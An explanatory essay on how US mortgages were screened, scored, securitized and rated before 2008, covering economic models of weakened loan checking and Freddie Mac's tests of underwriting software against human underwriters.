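# Automated underwriting, credit ratings and the decline of loan screening before 2008

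## How a mortgage was checked, scored, pooled and rated before 2008

Mortgage lenders must distinguish applicants who will repay from those who will not, which economists call screening. Between the mid-1990s and 2007, US lenders came to use automated underwriting for much of this work. The software predicts default from the application data and either recommends the loan or refers it to a person. Over the same period, lenders began selling most of their riskier loans to investors instead of keeping them. Those investors relied on credit ratings, which were also based on statistical models. When house prices fell, defaults far exceeded the models' forecasts, and the losses on mortgage securities contributed to the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

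People still disagree about whether checks on borrowers weakened before 2008 and, if so, why. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for Congress, blamed it on "human action and inaction" and not on "computer models gone haywire". But people and models worked together at almost every stage of lending. Following some real loans from application to investor shows who could have stopped a bad one and what consequences they faced if they didn't.

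### The file

Ashcraft and Schuermann (2008), in *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit*, followed one such group of subprime loans, which are loans to people with poor credit histories, for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. New Century Financial, a Californian company and the country's second-largest subprime lender, made the 3,949 loans, totaling $881 million, in the second quarter of 2006.

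The average borrower had a FICO credit score of 626. Software from the Fair Isaac Corporation computes this score from a person's credit history. It ranks people by the chance that they will miss a payment, or do worse, in the next two years. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) point out in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* that the score leaves out income and assets. The loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a percentage of the home's value, fills some of that gap, because a person who can make a large down payment probably has savings. It averaged 80% here. The debt-to-income ratio, which is monthly payments as a percentage of monthly income before tax, averaged 42%, counting property taxes, insurance and the borrower's other debts.

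A loan's documentation level records how much evidence of income and assets the borrower had to provide. With full documentation the borrower proves both. With limited documentation the lender gets some evidence of assets but none of income, and with no documentation it gets no evidence of either. Rajan and colleagues call loans at the two weaker levels low-documentation loans.

A lender could also tell from the file how the payment would change. About 88% of the pool by value had an interest rate that was fixed for two or three years and then moved with the market. For the most common contract, just over half of the pool, Ashcraft and Schuermann calculate that the monthly payment would rise by 32% by the thirty-first month even if market rates did not change. A borrower whose payments began at 40% of income would then be paying 53%. They guess that lenders expected such borrowers to refinance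 before the payment rose.

Most of this is hard information, meaning facts that a third party can verify. Soft information is what a loan officer learns but cannot prove to anyone else, such as signs that the borrower's job won't last or that the appraiser has inflated the value of the house. A later buyer of the loan doesn't see this information, only a row of numbers. An unverified income figure isn't hard information, but it looks the same in that row as a verified one.

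### The lender's own checks

The underwriter, the employee who decides whether an application meets the lender's standards, saw the most information about a loan. *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2019) explains that before software, underwriters applied knockout rules, which set maximum values for figures such as the loan-to-value ratio. They used their own judgment in borderline cases, where a strong credit history might make up for a high debt-to-income ratio. An early team of programmers who tried to reproduce this skill in software reported that underwriters regarded it as an art, which each generation taught to the next over years.

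The originator, the firm that made the loan, paid for this work out of the borrower's fees and the proceeds of selling loans. In Ashcraft and Schuermann's example, a $100 million portfolio sells for $102 million. An originator that kept a bad loan bore the whole loss on it. After a sale, the buyer could typically return the loan only if it defaulted within three months or if the originator had broken a promise in the sale contract. New Century made 26 such promises about its 2006 pool, including that no loan was already delinquent. By August 2007 it had bought back one loan, of $184,956, and it had been in bankruptcy since April.

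Moral hazard, the economists' term for taking less care because someone else bears the loss, could arise here. New Century's managers told the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner that they judged loan quality by whether Wall Street would buy the loans, the Orange County Business Journal reported.

Underwriting software used the same application but left out soft information. Feldman (1996) explained in *Mortgage Automation Threat* that the software handled the clear acceptances and refusals, which left staff more time for borderline files. The leading systems came from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored enterprises that buy and guarantee mortgages meeting their rules. By 2002 about two-thirds of home mortgages went through those systems or a lender's own equivalent, according to *Automated Underwriting*, a December 2006 post on the blog Credit Slips.

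When Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac bought a loan that its own software had approved, it both checked the loan and carried the credit risk. Feldman notes that for these loans the two companies even waived certain financial commitments they normally required from lenders. A lender paid to use the software and got a quick answer, along with some relief from responsibility for it.

New Century, by contrast, both owned its software, FastQual, and sold the loans. According to National Mortgage News' *New Century Unveils 12 Second Web Loan*, FastQual took in a mortgage broker's data and replied within 12 seconds with every loan product for which the borrower qualified. How far it replaced human underwriters is unclear. According to Credit Slips, lenders in 2006 typically still underwrote the riskier grades of subprime loan by hand, and Ashcraft and Schuermann call FastQual a submission and pre-approval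 system, so people probably read many of the files afterwards. Even so, the examiner found frequent exceptions to New Century's guidelines, as CFO (2008) reported. No program could correct for a wrong figure that a broker or an underwriter had typed in.

### The buyer's sample

Securitization means pooling loans and selling claims on their payments to investors. A subsidiary of the investment bank Goldman Sachs bought the New Century pool and sold it to a trust, a legal shell that issued securities and paid for the loans with the investors' money. These were private-label securities, meaning that no government-sponsored enterprise or government agency guaranteed them.

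Before buying a pool of loans, a securitizer would usually hire a due-diligence firm to review some of the files. Vicki Beal, an executive at one such firm, Clayton Holdings, described the process to the Inquiry Commission (*Testimony of Vicki Beal*, 2010). The client chose the sample, generally 10% to 20% of the pool, or roughly 400 to 800 files for a pool the size of New Century's, which had 3,949. Clayton's reviewers compared each file with the seller's guidelines and the client's tolerances, but did not verify that the documents were authentic. A loan that broke the guidelines without compensating factors got the worst grade, which the client could waive.

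The securitizer paid Clayton a fixed fee for each loan reviewed, whatever the reviewers found. Clayton therefore had no direct reason to pass bad loans, but it also had no stake in how the loans performed. The weak point was how the results were used. Clients used them partly to bargain over price, so a high failure rate could lower the price of a pool without removing the bad loans. The reports belonged to the client, and Beal knew of none that went on to investors or rating agencies. The securitizer could lose money on loans it had not yet sold and on any part of the deal it kept, but Ashcraft and Schuermann note that it could limit that exposure with credit derivatives, which work like insurance against default.

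### A $100 million pool with a 10% loss

The trust divided investors' claims on the pool's payments into tranches, which bear losses in a fixed order. The lowest tranche absorbs losses until it is wiped out, then the next one up starts to lose. The table scales the New Century trust down to $100 million, using the tranche widths and ratings that Ashcraft and Schuermann took from its prospectus, and applies a $10 million loss from the bottom up.

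| Tranches, by S&P rating | Size ($ million) | Loss ($ million) | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 79.35 | 0 | 0% |
| AA+ to AA− | 9.20 | 0 | 0% |
| A+ to A− | 4.90 | 3.45 | 70% |
| BBB+ to BBB− | 3.45 | 3.45 | 100% |
| BB+ and BB | 1.70 | 1.70 | 100% |
| Unrated | 1.40 | 1.40 | 100% |

The table leaves out the difference between the interest borrowers paid and the smaller amount the trust owed to investors and service firms. This margin, about 2.1% of the pool a year at the start, absorbed losses before any tranche did, so a real pool could lose somewhat more than the table implies before losses reached a given tranche.

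For the pool to lose 10%, about 27% of it has to default, if the trust loses 37 cents on each dollar of defaulted debt, an assumption Ashcraft and Schuermann take from the bank UBS. A loss of that size was plausible. With data up to August 2007, they projected a lifetime loss of 8.6% on this pool, or 17.2% on more cautious assumptions. Based on the table, a 17.2% loss would wipe out every slice below AA+ and part of the AA+ slice, but AAA investors would lose nothing.

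The BBB tranches are much more fragile. They lose nothing until the pool has lost 3.1%, but they are wiped out at 6.55%. Before 2008, collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities built from other securities, often pooled the lower tranches of many mortgage deals and divided the result into new tranches, with a new AAA tranche on top. Pooling helps when some deals fail and others don't. But if a CDO held the BBB tranches of a hundred deals like this one and every deal lost 10%, all its investors would lose everything, including those holding the AAA tranche. Rajan and colleagues cite $386 billion of CDOs issued in 2006, with home equity loans, most of them subprime, making up 26% of the underlying assets.

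### The rating and the investor

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of the risk that a debt will not be paid in full. To rate a mortgage tranche, the agency first estimated a distribution of losses for the pool from the loans' characteristics and the past behavior of similar loans. It then calculated C, the amount of protection against losses that the tranche needed. If an AAA rating allows a default probability p, C must satisfy P(L > C) = p, where L is the pool's loss. The lower tranches and the interest margin provide this protection. A lower rating allows a higher p and so requires a smaller C, which is why one pool of subprime loans could yield both AAA and BB securities.

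Rating agencies saw the loans' recorded characteristics and did only limited checks on the firms that had made and packaged them. Most said they relied partly on loan records from 1992 to 2000. Moody's published an example of how its model weighted loan characteristics, using a pool of borrowers with good credit. Its top rating required protection equal to 3.17% of the pool. Raising every loan-to-value ratio by five points increased that to 4.28%, but moving every borrower to a reduced-documentation program, which required less proof of income, increased it only to 3.35%.

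The securitizer paid for the rating. Standard & Poor's charged up to 0.12% of the amount for structured products. At that rate, the fee on the New Century deal would have been about $1 million. An agency that misrated the securities risked its reputation but lost none of its own money on them.

The last party was the investor, whose own money was at stake and who should have had the best reason to examine the securities carefully. Ashcraft and Schuermann use the Ohio Police & Fire Pension Fund as their example. Outside managers chose its bonds, for a fee, under rules that required each bond to be rated BBB− or better at purchase and the average rating to be A or better. Using a rating in place of one's own analysis, by choice or because a rule is based on ratings, is called ratings reliance. The managers also had to beat their peers and a market index. In June 2006 insurance on BBB-rated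 subprime securities paid 1.54% a year, compared with 0.48% for corporate bonds with the same rating, so a manager could raise returns by choosing subprime securities without breaking a rule. The fund's holdings of mortgage securities without government backing appear to have grown from $245 million to $740 million in a year. Any loss would fall on the fund, and through it on some 53,000 serving and retired police officers and firefighters and the towns that employed them.

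### How much lending worked this way

Lenders securitized about 30% of new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006, according to Rajan and colleagues. Over the same years, the low-documentation share of their sample of securitized subprime loans rose from about 25% to about 45%. Ashcraft and Schuermann, who divide the value of securities issued by the value of loans made, get lower figures but also find an increase, from 46% in 2001 to 75% in 2006. New subprime lending grew from $190 billion in 2001 to $600 billion in 2006.

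The average credit score in the sample rose from 611 to 636, even as borrowers made smaller down payments and documented less of their income. Of these measures, the credit score was the easiest for distant investors to read.

### Less effort or less skill

None of this establishes that anyone checked less carefully than before. If judgment did erode, either effort or skill could have declined. Effort falls when a lender has staff who could spot a bad loan but stops paying them to look, or overrules them. Skill falls when the staff can no longer spot one, perhaps because software has handled the ordinary files for years and nobody has passed on the art that Foote and colleagues describe. A lender short only of effort would still carefully screen the loans it meant to keep, and would do the same for the rest once it had a reason to. Lost skill should also show up in the loans it kept, and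 would take years to rebuild. Selling loans mainly threatens effort and software mainly threatens skill, but lenders adopted both in the same period, so their effects are hard to separate.

It is also possible that neither fell at a given firm. *The risk of relying on reputational capital* (2009), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, reports that the New Century examiner found no change over time in how the company did business. New Century's lending grew from $14 billion in 2002 to $60 billion in 2006, according to its CFO. A lender that had always been careless could lower the average quality of screening across the market just by growing.

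Suppose careful checking would have held the loss on the $100 million pool to 6%, and skipping it raised the loss to 10%. Investors in the tranches from BBB+ to A+ bear the extra $4 million, and an originator that has sold the loans and broken no promise bears none of it. The oversight externality is the part of the harm from reduced checking that falls on people other than the firm that reduced it. Its size depends on what buyers knew. If they had seen the carelessness and paid $4 million less for the loans, the originator would have borne the cost.

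The main questions about mortgages are how far checking declined between the mid-1990s and 2007, whether checkers made less effort or became less skilled, and how much of the damage fell outside the firms responsible. The same questions arise when firms now replace human checkers with AI while customers or the public carry part of the risk, but there is mostly no evidence to answer them. There is some for mortgages, because lenders kept records of millions of loans and a few years later it was known which of them had failed.

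## Economic models of why lenders and investors check less

Loan records can show that more borrowers defaulted, but defaults can rise for many reasons. To identify weaker checking in the records, we need a model of why a lender or an investor would stop checking and what would look different as a result. Economists have proposed several such models, which differ on who loses when checks are skipped. In one of them, skipping the checks is usually a good idea.

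### A check that the buyer cannot see

In the model by Rajan and colleagues, a borrower applies to a single lender, which gets the hard information for free. The lender can then pay a cost c, mostly for a loan officer's time, to get soft information. It then either offers an interest rate or refuses the loan. It sells a fixed share α of its loans to investors and can't choose which ones, so each loan has a probability α of being sold.

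Rajan and colleagues assume that the lender accepts a very good file and rejects a very poor one without further checking. Checking is profitable only for middling files, which might come from a safe borrower, a riskier one who is still worth lending to, or one who would lose the lender money at any interest rate. A loan officer who can tell these borrowers apart refuses the money-losing one and offers the safe one a lower rate, because the safe borrower would otherwise go elsewhere.

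Buyers see only the hard information and the interest rate, so the price they pay can't depend on anything else, including whether the loan officer asked any questions. Suppose buyers pay as if the lender had refused all the bad applicants. The lender then gets the same price for a bad loan as for a good one with the same paperwork, so it gains by making both. Buyers foresee this and pay less. A lender that sells all its loans gets this lower price whether or not it screens, so it has no reason to spend c on screening.

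In a hypothetical example, a lender's applicants all have the same middling file, and one in ten is bad. A bad loan costs whoever holds it $60,000. A check costs $1,000 and always finds a bad applicant. If the lender keeps every loan, a check saves it $6,000 on average. If it sells a share α of its loans at a price that just covers the amount lent, it bears losses only on the loans it keeps, so a check saves it $6,000(1 − α) on average. Checking stops paying once α exceeds 5/6, or about 83%.

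That calculation assumes that the lender makes no profit on a sale, which is true here only if buyers expect no checking. An unchecked pool breaks even only if each good loan is worth $6,667 more than the amount lent, because nine such gains have to offset one $60,000 loss. Buyers who believe that the lender checks will pay that $6,667 premium on every loan. Turning away a bad applicant then avoids a possible loss but also gives up a possible premium, so a check is worth only 6,000(1 − α) − 667α.

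| Share of loans sold | Value of a check if buyers expect no checking | Value of a check if buyers expect checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| 30% | $4,200 | $4,000 |
| 75% | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| 85% | $900 | $333 |

When α is at most 75%, the lender checks, as buyers expect. Above 83% it doesn't check, and buyers expect that too. In between, it would check only some files. Rajan and colleagues prove more generally that careful lending can last only while α is below one threshold, and lending on hard information alone only while α is above another. The table also shows that buyers' trust makes checking less attractive, because it raises the price they pay for a bad loan.

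The 83% threshold comes from round numbers, so its closeness to the share of subprime loans that lenders securitized in 2006 is a coincidence. The threshold would be 92% if a check cost $500 and 50% if it cost $3,000.

### What the model leaves out

Rajan and colleagues take α as given, although lenders chose to sell loans, partly to free up capital for more lending. They argue that explaining this choice would not change their predictions.

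Economic models also cover lenders that can choose which loans to sell. Such a lender keeps the loans its loan officers know to be good and sells the rest, including those it knows to be bad. It may check borrowers as carefully as ever, yet buyers still end up with worse loans, so bad sold loans do not prove that lenders checked less.

The model also treats sales as final, whereas real buyers could return loans that defaulted early. *The Credit Crisis* (Diamond and Rajan, 2008) explains why this gave lenders less reason to be careful than one might expect. (This Rajan is Raghuram, not the Uday Rajan of the soft-information model.) While house prices rose, borrowers who couldn't afford their payments could borrow against the gain and keep paying, so few bad loans defaulted early enough to be returned. The model leaves out reputation too, and a lender that expects to sell to the same buyers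 for years has more to lose than one that sells once.

The model's biggest limitation on the question of skill is that it assumes spending c always buys equally good information. If loan officers have instead become less skilled and catch fewer than one in six bad applicants, a $1,000 check in the example isn't worth paying for, even if the lender keeps every loan.

### Who pays when buyers are not fooled

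Investors in this model don't lose money on average, although people often cite it to explain why investors lost money. Rajan and colleagues describe them as "fully rational". They expect lenders to skip the checks, so they pay less for the loans. The lender bears the cost. In the example, a lender that sells every loan and could prove that it checked would earn nine premiums of $6,667 on every ten applicants and spend $10,000 on checks, for a profit of $50,000. Because it can't prove that it checked, it earns nothing. The safest borrowers lose too, because nobody identifies them and offers them the cheaper loan.

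The harm reaches outsiders only if something else goes wrong, such as buyers overestimating how much checking takes place. If they pay the premium for checks that have stopped, they lose $6,667 a loan. They could easily make this mistake by relying on old data, since a default model fitted to loans from the years of careful lending covers only borrowers whom a loan officer had approved. Once loan officers stop checking, borrowers with the same credit scores and down payments are more likely to default. This is an instance of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that statistical relationships break down when the incentives behind them change. Rajan and colleagues found that a default model fitted to early loans underpredicted defaults on later ones. They add that collecting a longer history may make the problem worse, because it mixes loans from both periods.

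A guarantee can also shift losses from buyers to the guarantor. If a government or an insurer charges too little for promising to cover bad loans, buyers have no reason to pay less for loans that nobody checked.

The harm spreads most widely through runs, when short-term lenders refuse to renew their loans. Diamond and Rajan point out that banks had bought mortgage securities with short-term debt. When house prices fell, the securities lost value and banks found it hard to borrow against them. Banks then sold, which pushed prices down further. After Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, lending between banks froze. Governments guaranteed bank debt and put in capital, so people who had never owned a mortgage security also bore some of the cost.

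Diamond and Rajan raise a puzzle about this account. If originators knew that the loans were getting worse, why did they keep so many of the securities, including AAA ones that they could easily have sold? Diamond and Rajan conjecture that bankers thought the securities were good investments. AAA mortgage securities paid more interest than AAA corporate bonds, and a trader who bought them could collect a bonus on the difference without setting anything aside for a rare, large loss.

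Banks bought some of the securities themselves, which is hard to explain if lenders stopped checking simply because a stranger would bear the loss. It is easier to explain if the people who made the loans and the people who bought the securities worked in different parts of the bank. Rajan and colleagues borrowed their idea from the economist Jeremy Stein, who argued that managers within a firm stop gathering information they can't convey to their superiors.

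### Twenty investors and one review

Investors could have examined the loans themselves. Suppose a $200,000 review of the files would save a pool $2 million by keeping out bad loans. If 20 investors own equal shares, each gains $100,000 from the review, so none will pay for it alone. They could split the bill at $10,000 each, but an investor who refuses to contribute still gains the $100,000 if the others pay. With fewer than ten investors, each would gain more than the review costs, though each would still prefer that another paid.

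Tranches change this because the holders no longer have equal shares. In the $100 million version of the New Century pool, cutting the loss from 10% to 8% would save $2 million. All of it would go to the tranches rated A+ to A−, and none to the AAA investors, who supplied 79% of the money. A single investor who owned the A+ to A− tranches would gladly pay for the review. Tranching can therefore give a few investors a strong reason to check. Diamond and Rajan describe this as part of the original appeal of securitization, since the riskiest claims could go to people able to evaluate them. CDOs undid some of this by spreading the riskier claims among many investors again.

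A rating agency is another answer to free-riding, since it does the checking once for all investors. But investors who haven't paid can also use a published rating, so it is easier to charge the issuer. The models of ratings deal with the effects of charging issuers.

### Honest ratings, chosen by the seller

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, show that ratings can be too high even if every agency reports what it believes. In their model, an issuer collects several ratings, discloses only the most favorable and then auctions the asset. The agencies mostly agree about simple assets, so the issuer gains little by shopping around unless the asset is complex enough for them to disagree.

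Suppose a pool will lose 10%, and each agency independently estimates either 8% or 12% with equal probability. A single agency's estimate is right on average. An issuer that asks two agencies and publishes the lower estimate will publish 8% three times out of four, and the average published figure will be 9%. With four agencies, the average is 8.25%. If the estimates were instead 9.9% or 10.1%, asking two agencies would lower the average by only 0.05 percentage points.

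The key assumption is that buyers don't allow for the issuer's selection of ratings. An investor who knew that the issuer had consulted two agencies could add the missing point back.

### Agencies that shade the truth

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models rating agencies that can lie. An agency sets a fee, studies an investment and proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it publishes the rating, and it has no reason to publish a bad one. An agency that concludes an investment is bad therefore earns the fee only if it calls the investment good.

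An agency that lies about a rating loses future business only if its private conclusion was correct and the investment then defaults. If e is the chance that the conclusion is correct, p the chance that a bad investment defaults, and ρ the value of future business, the agency inflates the rating when its fee exceeds e × p × ρ. With invented values of 90% for e, 20% for p and $10 million for ρ, the expected cost of lying is $1.8 million, well above the fee of about $1 million on a deal the size of New Century's. If a housing boom cuts p to 10%, the expected cost falls to $0.9 million, which is less than the fee, so the agency inflates the rating.

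How much the agency can charge depends on the investors. Sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives and ignore an inflated rating, while trusting investors take it at face value and buy more than they otherwise would. Bolton and colleagues suggest that trusting investors might be pension fund managers whose pay barely depends on how their purchases perform, or who must buy according to ratings, as the Ohio fund's managers did. These investors pay too much, so outsiders do lose money in this model, even without a run or a guarantee.

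When a single agency inflates its ratings, the market as a whole does worse than it would with no agency. In many cases two agencies do more harm than one, because the issuer can shop between them.

Bolton and colleagues assume that after a default everyone can tell whether the agency lied. They admit that this is somewhat extreme. If investors can't tell, an agency has even less to lose by lying. Their main model also takes the value of reputation as given, but they derive it in a two-period version and find that the market still works better with one agency than with two.

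### Rules written in ratings

A credit rating can be valuable even if nobody believes it. Suppose a rule requires a bank to fund $8 of every $100 of ordinary bonds with its shareholders' money but only $2 of every $100 of AAA bonds, and shareholders' money costs 10 percentage points a year more than debt. The AAA label then saves the bank 60 cents a year on each $100 of bonds, even if the bank knows they are risky. The bank will pay extra for bonds with the label and the issuer will pay the agency to provide it, while the people the rule was supposed to protect carry the risk.

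Opp, Opp and Harris find in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* that rules favoring highly rated securities always increase the volume of those securities, but may make ratings either more or less informative. A modest regulatory advantage might make issuers pay more for a rating that is hard to get, while a very large one could make a high rating worth buying even if it conveys no information.

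Efing's results are also mixed. In his model, a regulator can't see how risky a bank's assets are and can use an agency's ratings instead. Truthful ratings let the regulator restrain risky investment without also reducing safe investment. If the agency and the bank collude, the regulator does better to ignore ratings. Welfare is highest if the regulator keeps using ratings and disciplines the agencies, but this assumes it can catch them.

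### Debt that nobody has a reason to examine

Dang, Gorton and Holmström (2009), in *Opacity and the Optimality of Debt for Liquidity Provision*, argue that missing checks can be beneficial, whereas the models above treat them as a fault. They argue that people trade most, and are best off, when neither side has private information about what they are trading. If one side might have investigated in secret, the other worries about being cheated and trades less. Debt prevents this better than other securities because its payoff is usually the same whatever the investigator finds.

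If a debt of $80,000 is secured on a house that is equally likely to be worth $110,000 or $90,000, it pays $80,000 either way, so a buyer gains nothing by finding out the house's value. If bad news then lowers the two possible values to $90,000 and $70,000, the debt will pay $80,000 or $70,000 and is worth $75,000 on average. A buyer who investigates before paying $75,000 avoids a $5,000 loss half the time, which is worth $2,500 on average. If investigating costs $1,000, the buyer will now do it, and the seller knows this. In *Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises* (2020), Dang, Gorton and Holmström show that the two sides respond by trading less than the debt's expected value. In this example they could trade a smaller debt of $74,000 for $72,000, so that the buyer would gain only $1,000 by investigating, no more than it costs.

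On this view, investors who never checked the loans behind AAA mortgage securities behaved sensibly, and the trouble began once the news gave them a reason to check. The argument is much weaker for the riskier BBB tranches, whose buyers could have learned something useful by checking from the start.

In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *A good paper and model of (part of) the financial crisis* (2012), Gary Gorton and Guillermo Ordoñez describe a credit boom in which nobody checks collateral, borrowers with poor collateral get loans, and information about everyone goes out of date. A small shock then makes lenders start checking, and output falls. A planner acting for society would produce more information than private lenders do, but wouldn't always try to eliminate the economy's vulnerability to such shocks.

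### Telling the explanations apart

Most of these models imply that more bad loans reach investors under good labels, so the fact that this happened doesn't show which model is right. They also depend on quantities that nobody outside the firms observed, such as the cost of a check, the value of an agency's reputation or the proportion of trusting investors. With different values, the same models predict careful lenders and honest agencies.

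Rajan and colleagues found that interest rates had converged among borrowers with the same credit score, most of all among those with low scores. Lenders without soft information would produce this pattern, because they can't tell these borrowers apart and charge them similar rates. If securitization had simply made funding cheaper, so that riskier borrowers became worth lending to and lenders checked them as carefully as before, rates should have spread out, because lenders would have charged the riskier borrowers more. The convergence counts against cheaper funding as the whole explanation, but it could also come from lenders' growing confidence in the scores themselves.

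Underwriting software hardly appears in any of this theory. The soft-information model treats hard information as free and its quality as fixed. But better software would make the loan officer's opinion worth less, because it would catch some of the risky applicants she used to catch. If it caught nearly all of them, a lender that stopped paying for her opinion would lose very little.

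## Tests of underwriting software against human underwriters

How much a lender loses by giving up its underwriters' opinions depends on how good those opinions were. Freddie Mac was able to measure their quality in the mid-1990s, when human underwriters judged loans that were also scored with a one-page scorecard. The underwriters did very badly. The result is hard to dismiss, but it covers only part of an underwriter's job.

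### From copying underwriters to predicting defaults

Whenever interest rates fell, homeowners rushed to refinance and lenders ran short of underwriters. During the boom of 1992–93, loans took two months on average to close, according to *Friend or Foe to Low-Mod Households and Neighborhoods?* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003), a paper by three Freddie Mac employees. Several firms wrote software to speed up underwriting, and the obvious method was to copy the underwriters. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, introduced a system called CLUES in 1993. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) reports that its developers worked out the rules by observing expert underwriters, and that Countrywide mainly wanted each employee to handle more loans.

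Software that copies underwriters also copies their mistakes. Foote and colleagues quote an industry professional who wrote that by 1995 people seriously questioned the accuracy of these systems, and that their builders had hardly considered whether the underwriters' reasoning was sound. The doubts were reasonable, because defaults are rare and any one underwriter sees few of them. If she approves 500 loans a year and 2% eventually fail, she has ten failures a year to learn from, provided she hears about them. Those ten loans differ in down payment, credit history, income and much else, so they are too few for her to learn how large a down payment makes up for a poor credit history.

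The other approach was to collect many loan records and estimate which characteristics were associated with default. PMI, a mortgage insurer, had been working on such a system since the 1980s. Freddie Mac's modelers found that borrowers with FICO scores below 620 were more than 18 times as likely to face foreclosure as those with scores above 660. The debt-to-income ratio, which underwriters had always watched closely, predicted default only weakly. Foote and colleagues explain that default usually follows a shock, such as a lost job, when the house is worth less than the debt. A borrower who loses all her income can't make the payments, whether they had taken 25% or 45% of it.

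In July 1995 Freddie Mac wrote to its lenders recommending a basic review for credit scores above 660 and an especially detailed one for scores below 620. Economists later used the 620 cutoff to study securitization. Freddie Mac released Loan Prospector to the public the same year, and Fannie Mae released Desktop Underwriter. Loan Prospector used statistical rules from the start. Early versions of Desktop Underwriter mostly automated Fannie Mae's manual guidelines, and Johnson and Tzur-Ilan date its switch to similar statistical rules to around 1997.

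Lenders adopted the two systems slowly. An approval from Loan Prospector cost about $400 in late 1995, and neither company accepted the other's decisions. In the first half of 1997, less than a quarter of eligible loans went through either system. Usage rose sharply with the refinancing boom of 1998.

### Three loans on the Gold Measure Worksheet

Freddie Mac also used its statistical findings to create a paper form, the Gold Measure Worksheet, for Affordable Gold, a program that allowed smaller down payments and higher debt-to-income ratios than usual. An underwriter added risk units for features that made default more likely and subtracted them for features that made it less likely. A loan with 15 units or fewer met Freddie Mac's standards. Foote and colleagues worked through three hypothetical 30-year loans, with the units for each feature in brackets here.

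| | Loan A | Loan B | Loan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan-to-value ratio | 90% (0) | 90% (0) | 99.5% (+13) |
| FICO score | Over 790 (−16) | 640 (+17) | Over 790 (−16) |
| Debt-to-income ratio | Over 50.5% (+30) | Below 32.6% (0) | 50.5% (+18) |
| Months of savings in reserve | 2–3 (0) | 2–3 (0) | 5 (−6) |
| Interest rate | Fixed (0) | Fixed (0) | Adjustable (+6) |
| Total risk units | 14 | 17 | 15 |

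Loan A's borrower would spend more than half of her income on debt. Affordable Gold normally limited this share to 38%, or 42% in some cases, so a knockout rule would have refused her. On the worksheet, she gets 30 units for her debts, but her excellent credit score takes off 16, and she passes by one unit. Loan B's borrower spends less than a third of her income on debt, but her credit score alone puts her over the worksheet's limit.

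Foote and colleagues interpret the worksheet as giving little weight to the debt-to-income ratio. That is hard to see in these examples, where moving from the lowest ratio to the highest worsens the score by 30 units, and moving from the best credit score to 640 worsens it by 33. The bigger change is that one bad figure no longer disqualified an application by itself. Underwriters could always weigh strengths against weaknesses using their own judgment, but the worksheet applied the same trade-offs to everyone.

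### The contest

In 1995 Freddie Mac bought about 1,000 Affordable Gold loans that a major lender had made in 1993 and 1994. Its quality-control investigators then reported that the loans fell outside its guidelines. Staff scored 700 of them on the worksheet in a few hours, and about half passed. Human underwriters took six months to review all 1,000 files. They also passed about half, but the loans they passed were substantially different from those that passed on the worksheet.

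Freddie Mac then followed the loans to see which ones went bad. Foote and colleagues take the results from an article Straka published in 2000. In the first three years, loans that failed the worksheet went into foreclosure almost three times as often as loans that passed, and fell 30 days behind nine times as often. The loans that the underwriters failed did almost exactly as well as the ones they passed, and Straka wrote that the underwriters' ratings "performed not much better (if better) than flipping coins".

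Gates, Perry and Zorn went back to the same loans in 2002 and ran them through emulations of Loan Prospector's 1995 and 2000 versions. Gates, Waldron and Zorn give the full breakdown, which compares each group's rate of 90-day delinquency up to mid-2001 with the sample average. A value of 1.00 means the group's rate equals that average.

| | Share of loans, 1995 version | Relative delinquency, 1995 version | Share of loans, 2000 version | Relative delinquency, 2000 version |
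|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and underwriters both accepted | 24.0% | 0.21 | 44.7% | 0.66 |
| Only the software accepted | 20.8% | 0.21 | 42.7% | 0.75 |
| Only the underwriters accepted | 27.5% | 1.75 | 6.9% | 3.52 |
| Neither accepted | 27.7% | 1.52 | 5.8% | 2.55 |

Overall, the underwriters accepted 51.6% of the loans, which went delinquent at 1.04 times the average rate. The 1995 software accepted 44.8%, which went delinquent at about a fifth of the average rate. The 2000 version accepted more than 87%, far more than the underwriters, yet its loans went delinquent at only 0.70 times the average rate.

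Loans that the 1995 software accepted performed the same whether or not the underwriters had agreed. Among the loans it rejected, those the underwriters favored performed slightly worse than the others, though that gap could easily be chance. The underwriters' judgments added no information about loan performance beyond the software's decision.

A statistical footnote in the paper implies that about 10% of the sample, or roughly 100 loans, fell 90 days behind. On that basis, the underwriters accepted about 55 of these loans and the 1995 software about 10. These are small numbers, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

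Freddie Mac used the 2000 version's better predictions mainly to accept more borrowers, though it could have used them to cut its losses. The loans this version accepted went delinquent more than three times as often as those the 1995 version accepted. If the 2000 version accepted every loan that the 1995 version did, the additional loans, about 43% of the sample, had a delinquency rate around 1.2 times the average.

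### What the contest left out

The lender's own underwriters had approved all of these loans before Freddie Mac bought them. If they had already rejected the applicants with the worst files, the second group of underwriters had to find weaknesses that people like themselves had missed. The worksheet used credit scores, which the lender may not have considered. The results might have been closer if the test had covered all the original applicants. The second group's disadvantage was probably modest, though, because they rejected about half of the loans. Either the first screening was loose or underwriters disagreed about what a bad loan looked like, and both would reflect poorly on their judgment.

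The 2000 software had its own advantage, because its builders worked after many of these loans had already gone bad or survived, and they probably fitted it to other loans from the same years. An out-of-time test, which fits a model on loans from one period and checks it on loans from a later one, is harder to pass. The 1995 version's result is more impressive because most of the delinquencies it predicted hadn't happened yet. Freddie Mac was not a neutral judge, since it owned the software, ran the comparison, and had promised a skeptical senator that automated underwriting would be good for borrowers.

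House prices did not fall nationally while Freddie Mac followed these loans, so a borrower who lost her job could usually sell the house and repay the debt. Relative delinquency rates also measure only how well the software ranked loans. If every borrower had become three times as likely to default, the ranking could have looked just as good while losses tripled. Getting the level right is a separate problem, and the default model that Rajan and colleagues fitted to early loans predicted too few defaults on later ones.

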